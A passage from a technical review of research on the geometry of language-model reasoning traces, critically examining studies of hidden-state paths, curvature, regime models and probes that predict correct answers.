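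In both accounts, useful information appears in the middle layers, and attention lets the model retrieve earlier results instead of carrying them along. The rough match in depth is encouraging, given how different the models and methods are. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the final layers mainly prepare the next word, which is another reason not to treat the deep-layer peak at the Result marker as a sign of computation.

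Gurnee and colleagues found that about 25 word directions are typically active in one hidden state. Chun and colleagues measured how hidden states differ between problems and reported a dimension of about 10. The two numbers are not comparable, because if the hidden state for every problem combined the same 25 directions in the same amounts, the dimension would be zero.

Gurnee and colleagues offer better evidence that space is limited. While Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, its J-space held only about six of them at a time, though the model may have dropped the others because it did not need them. Their stronger evidence is that models could think about two concepts at once but had difficulty holding a concept in the J-space while solving a multi-step arithmetic problem. If this limit also applies to written reasoning, it could explain why a model keeps so few answers separable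 despite having thousands of dimensions.

Models seem to rely less on the J-space when they write out their steps. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-space's ten most active directions at each token, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on GSM8K fell much less with a chain of thought than without one. They interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold internally. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) begins to compare the J-space with the text directly. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the J-space and the text developed more similarly in faithful chains than in unfaithful ones, especially near the end.

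The same method could test the pulses. "True" and "False" are common words that probably have their own directions in the J-space. Researchers could swap them for node 5 while the model works on node 11, and check whether node 11's answer changes when it should. If it did, that would show that the model computes with the value that the pulse makes separable. An unchanged answer would be harder to interpret, because Gurnee and colleagues found that some routine computations bypass the J-space, and a single "and" may be one of them.

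## Do reasoning traces follow regular paths through representation space?

Chun and colleagues measured pulses for one answer at a time, while other researchers treat the whole chain of thought as motion through representation space. Each reasoning step moves the hidden state, so a ten-step chain becomes a path through ten points, with a velocity between steps and a curvature where it turns. If reasoning has a geometry of its own, two arguments with the same structure should follow similar paths even when one is about weather and the other about sport. But texts with similar wording also produce similar paths, whether or not the model is reasoning. In most of the studies, it is hard to tell whether similar paths come from the structure of the reasoning or from the wording.

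### From a chain of thought to a path

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, define these quantities formally. Each step of a growing text gives one point $\mathbf{y}_t$, which represents that step in the context of everything before it. They assume that the points lie on a smooth curve, and they estimate its velocity from the difference between successive points. For curvature, they use the reciprocal of the radius $R_t$ of the circle through three successive points (the Menger curvature):

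$$\Delta\mathbf{y}_t = \mathbf{y}_t - \mathbf{y}_{t-1}, \qquad c_t = \frac{1}{R_t} = \frac{2\sin\varphi_t}{\lVert \mathbf{y}_{t+1} - \mathbf{y}_{t-1} \rVert}$$

Here $\varphi_t$ is the triangle's angle at the middle point. A path through (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) has a curvature of 1.41. Doubling all the distances halves the curvature to 0.71, although the path still turns by 90 degrees. Menger curvature therefore depends on both how sharply a path turns and how far apart its points are.

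To measure the path of a reasoning trace, a researcher must choose a layer, decide where each step begins and ends, and choose how to represent a step's tokens as one point. The final layer is mainly used to predict the next token, so its path may differ from one in the middle layers. Averaging over a step's tokens obscures differences between them, while using a single token makes the result depend on which token is chosen.

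The choice of step boundaries can change the result. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, treats every token as a step and finds that the cosine between successive velocities is about −0.4 for law, mathematics, science and code in both models tested. Anderson calls this a universal oscillation and suggests that attention and feed-forward blocks drive reasoning in opposing directions. But a path through unrelated points turns by about 120 degrees at each step, which gives a cosine of −0.5. A cosine of −0.4 is a turn of 114 degrees, which is typical of GPT-2 XL reading ordinary sentences, so the oscillation is probably a general property of text measured token by token.

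### One argument, twenty topics, four languages

Zhou and colleagues used larger steps and tried to separate logic from subject matter. GPT-5 wrote 30 abstract arguments with 8 to 16 steps each, then rewrote each one for 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. The researchers ran the resulting 2,430 texts through six Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and averaged the final layer's hidden states over each step's tokens.

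They then compared texts that share an argument, a topic or a language. The table gives the average cosine similarity for position and velocity, and the average correlation for curvature. In the shuffled texts, the steps are in random order.

| Model | Measure | Same logic | Same topic | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| | Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
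| | Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | Position | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| | Velocity | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| | Curvature | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B, shuffled | Position | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| | Velocity | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| | Curvature | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The position of a reasoning trace in representation space depends mostly on its language, but its velocity and curvature depend mostly on its logic. Zhou and colleagues conclude that logic controls the velocity of reasoning, which they say challenges the view that language models are "stochastic parrots" that reproduce patterns of words without understanding them.

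Subtracting consecutive points explains part of the result by itself. Suppose each point is the sum of a constant set by the topic and language, plus a part that depends on the step, $\mathbf{y}_t = \mathbf{a} + \mathbf{s}_t$. The velocity is then $\mathbf{s}_t - \mathbf{s}_{t-1}$, which doesn't include the constant. With the constant gone, whatever the texts share at each step stands out more, whether or not it is logic.

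Versions of the same argument share some wording and sentence structure as well as logic. If one step is a conditional and the next is a short statement of fact, every version has a sentence with "if" followed by a short sentence. Each version has 79 counterparts, 19 of them in the same language. If all pairs count equally, the velocity similarity of 0.17 could come from an average of 0.5 within languages and 0.06 between them. Shared words could therefore account for nearly all of the similarity.

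Shared words can't account for the curvature correlations. Even if curvature correlated perfectly within each language, an overall average of 0.53 would require a correlation of about 0.38 between languages. Sentence length might explain this, because long and short steps probably come in much the same order in all four languages. An average over a few tokens is noisier than an average over many, so short steps tend to lie farther from their neighbours, and Menger curvature falls with distance (for three equidistant points, it is 1.73 divided by the distance).

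The shuffled texts don't show whether the similarities come from logic or from wording and length. If each text is shuffled separately, the third step of one version no longer corresponds to the third step of another, so both kinds of similarity disappear. A better control would shuffle all versions of an argument in the same way. This would break the logic but keep the wording matched, so any remaining similarity could not be due to the order of the inferences. Another control would add or remove a "not" to make an argument invalid and check whether the path changes more than it does after an equally small edit that leaves the argument valid.

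The models in this study only read arguments that GPT-5 had written, and Zhou and colleagues restrict their claims to understanding. Their results therefore do not show whether a model's own reasoning follows such paths. They also do not relate the geometry to accuracy.

### Do larger models follow simpler paths?

Anderson studied more than 25,000 chains of thought that Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B generated themselves. The models' tasks were to sort US Supreme Court opinions by issue, solve mathematics problems from GSM8K, answer graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and complete programming tasks from HumanEval.

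The main measure is the ratio of a global dimension to a local dimension. The global dimension is the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance among the chains' starting hidden states. The local dimension is the same count for the tokens within one chain, and Anderson takes the median over chains. Anderson interprets a high ratio to mean that the representation is tangled, and a ratio near 1 to mean that it is flat. The last column below is the global dimension divided by the ratio.

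| Domain | Global dimension, 8B → 70B | Ratio, 8B → 70B | Implied local dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 501 → 274 | 9.82 → 0.98 | 51 → 280 |
| Mathematics | 501 → 501 | 9.82 → 9.82 | 51 → 51 |
| Science | 237 → 235 | 4.65 → 1.03 | 51 → 228 |
| Code | 115 → 92 | 1.12 → 1.10 | 103 → 84 |

Anderson describes legal reasoning as crystallising in the larger model, while mathematics and science stay "liquid". Code forms a "lattice" of separate strategies, because its starting points fall into clearer clusters in the larger model. (The silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate clusters, rises from 0.13 to 0.42.)

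The starting hidden state is taken at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The global dimension and the clusters therefore describe how varied the problems are, not the reasoning. They also depend on the number of problems. HumanEval has only 164, so its starting states can span at most 163 dimensions after centring, while there were 5,000 legal cases and 7,473 mathematics problems.

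A ratio of these two dimensions cannot detect tangling either. If 100 chains start in 100 perpendicular directions and each moves in a straight line, the global dimension is 95 and the local dimension is 1, so the ratio is 95 even though the paths aren't tangled.

In law, the implied local dimensions are also hard to reconcile with simpler paths. The ratio falls tenfold because the global dimension falls by a factor of 1.8 while the local dimension rises by a factor of 5.5, so the larger model's individual chains would spread over many more dimensions. The value 51 also appears in four of the eight conditions, across three unrelated domains, and 501 appears in three. These repeated values look more like a limit in the calculation than a property of the models. Anderson's discussion also gives the smaller model's ratio for law as about 1.1, which would mean there was hardly any tangling to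 undo.

Anderson acknowledges that two model sizes cannot distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one, so they would be weak evidence for a phase transition even with a sound measure. The models also come from different releases of Llama, so they differ in more than size. The ratio is too unreliable to support conclusions about how reasoning differs between domains.

### Predicting the end from the beginning

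Anderson also trained small networks to predict a chain's final hidden state from its starting one, without the steps in between. The best network also received the first velocity, which is the change in hidden state from the prompt's last token to the chain's first. On new legal tasks, a separately trained decoder recovered the answer's first token from the predicted hidden state in 63.6% of cases, 10 percentage points above the baseline.

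This experiment used only the 8-billion-parameter model, in which legal reasoning was supposedly still tangled, so it doesn't support the idea that untangling makes endpoints easier to predict. The starting hidden state may also already contain a good guess at the answer. Training a decoder directly on that state would show how much the predicted endpoint adds. Nested true-or-false expressions would be a harder test. Ministral rarely solves them without written steps, so a network that predicted the endpoint would have to do the calculation itself.

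### Drift, noise and regimes

It is less ambitious to predict only the next step. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, describe a chain of thought as a particle that drifts in a preferred direction while random forces push it around. The drift depends on where the particle is and on a hidden regime $z_t$, which can change from one sentence to the next:

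$$\mathbf{h}_{t+1} = \mathbf{h}_t + V\big(M_{z_t}V^{\top}\mathbf{h}_t + \mathbf{b}_{z_t}\big) + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_t$$

The columns of $V$ are 40 principal components, $M_{z_t}$ and $\mathbf{b}_{z_t}$ determine the drift in each regime, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_t$ is noise whose size also depends on the regime.

Carson and Reisizadeh fitted this model to about 40,000 transitions between sentences from eight language models, using the final layer's hidden state after each sentence. The 40 components contain only about half the variance. A single linear rule predicted the next hidden state with an $R^2$ of 0.51, and using four regimes raised this to 0.68. They suggest that the regimes correspond to phases such as breaking a problem down, exploring, assembling an answer and getting stuck in a loop.

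We can infer little about reasoning from the 0.51. In one dimension, a linear rule reaches that value if successive hidden states correlate at 0.71, and sentences about the same problem could correlate that strongly just because they share a topic. The improvement from adding regimes is more interesting, but the regimes could also reflect different kinds of sentences, such as equations and prose. The fitted dynamics carried over better between tasks than between language models. A model fitted to Llama 2 70B on GSM8K reached 0.73 on new chains of the same kind and 0.65 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, but only 0.48 for Mistral 7B on GSM8K.

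Carson and Reisizadeh also tested their approach on chains where they had inserted misinformation. With three regimes, it correctly predicted in 88% of cases whether Llama 2 70B would end up accepting the false claim, compared with 68% for a recurrent network. This is better evidence that the regimes capture something about behaviour, because the prediction covers what the language model accepts as well as its hidden states.

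### From deduction to arithmetic

Labelled text makes it easier to test whether phases such as decomposition have their own place in the hidden states. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) sorted parts of mathematical reasoning into eight operations based on George Pólya's book *How to Solve It*, including decomposing a problem, recalling a formula, deduction and arithmetic. GPT-5 labelled the operations in correct chains from Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 4 31B. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 64 of the 84 passages checked.

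Jeong and colleagues reduced the hidden states to the seven dimensions that best separate the eight operations. For each operation, they calculated the direction from the average of all other passages to the average for that operation, then measured how well these directions identified operations in new passages. The middle layers did best in all three models. The table gives the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing, for hidden states averaged over each passage and for classifiers that receive only the passage's position in the chain or only its words.

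| Model | Position only | Words only | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

In Qwen 2.5 7B, the hidden states beat the words by a smaller margin, 0.041.

This study tests the objection about wording more thoroughly than the others. The hidden states remained informative for passages full of words typical of a different operation (0.919 for Qwen 3 8B) and for passages at similar positions in the chain (at least 0.916). When Jeong and colleagues compared passages with similar words but different operations against passages with different words but the same operation, the operation mattered more for all eight, although the difference was statistically clear for only five. Even identical tokens had different hidden states in different operations. These states were mixed together in the early layers, separated in the middle-to-late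 layers and more mixed again at the end.

Individual words and position therefore can't explain the separation. But GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text, so the text must contain the information that defines each operation. The word classifiers ignore word order, so a model that uses it could outperform them. The results show that a model represents which operation a passage performs, but it might do this equally well when reading someone else's solution to a problem it couldn't solve. Running the same chains through a much weaker model would test this. If its hidden states separated the operations just as well, the separation would come from reading the solution rather than from solving the problem.

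Jeong and colleagues also reran the model on the same text, but prevented the first token of an operation from attending to the 30 tokens before it. That token's hidden state then matched the operation's direction less well, so the preceding text helps to create the representation. This is unsurprising, because a first token such as "So" carries little information by itself. The experiment did not test whether the operation's direction affects what the model writes next.

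The directions also work almost as well on passages that contain factual errors. In chains from Qwen 3 8B that ended in a wrong answer, the AUROC was 0.955 for passages with a factual error and 0.971 for comparable passages without one. A model can apparently represent a step as a deduction even when the deduction is wrong, so these directions would be a poor way to find errors.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

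In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of error in the path of a model's hidden states. They had versions of Llama 3.1 8B solve GSM8K problems in numbered steps, and recorded the hidden state just before each step's label and just before the final-answer marker. In the instruction-tuned version, the average distance between the first two recorded states was nearly the same for correct solutions (170.1) and incorrect ones (169.8). The average distance from the last step to the answer marker was longer for correct solutions (115.0) than for incorrect ones (101.6).

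A classifier using the end of the path predicted whether the answer would be right with an average AUROC of 0.83 across layers and 0.87 at the best layer. Features from the first few steps gave only 0.61 to 0.63. Wrong solutions can also be longer or receive lower confidence from the model, so Sun and colleagues compared the best-layer classifier with simpler predictors. Averaged over three runs, the classifier scored 0.852, compared with 0.765 for measures based on the model's output probabilities and 0.649 for the number of steps.

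They conclude that correctness depends on both the model's final state and how the model reaches it. But the final state alone gave an average of 0.81, and adding the last movement raised it by only 0.02. The prediction also comes only after the model has written its last step, which often contains the answer. Some of the signal may therefore come from mistakes visible in the text, so a classifier that reads only the written solution would be a good comparison.

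The predictor did not transfer well. It scored 0.73 on MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems, and 0.64 on MMLU. On GSM8K, it fell to 0.60 when the model could choose its own format. The signal nearly disappeared when the format changed, so it cannot be a general mark of sound reasoning. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) offers one possible explanation. It reports that the direction separating good reasoning from bad varies with the type of step, such as planning or recalling a fact, so a single linear probe for all steps works poorly.

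Measuring motion between layers instead of steps has a similar problem. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with candidate answers and measured how the hidden states changed from layer to layer. Simple measures such as speed, acceleration and curvature did not consistently identify the right answer across datasets. A recurrent network trained on the full changes, including their directions, did better and transferred to other datasets. If there is a general signal, it is therefore more complicated than a smoother or faster path.

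Sun and colleagues also tried to correct the path during reasoning. They averaged the paths of correct solutions, and whenever a new solution strayed too far from this average, they pushed its hidden state back. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on problems that took the model six steps and from 67.7% to 75.4% on those that took seven, but hardly changed on shorter ones. The intervention did change the model's answers, but the numbers are small: the percentages are consistent with a net gain of 13 correct answers among 171 six-step problems and 5 among 65 seven-step problems. Pushing towards the average path of wrong solutions would show whether the direction matters or whether any pull towards a typical path helps.
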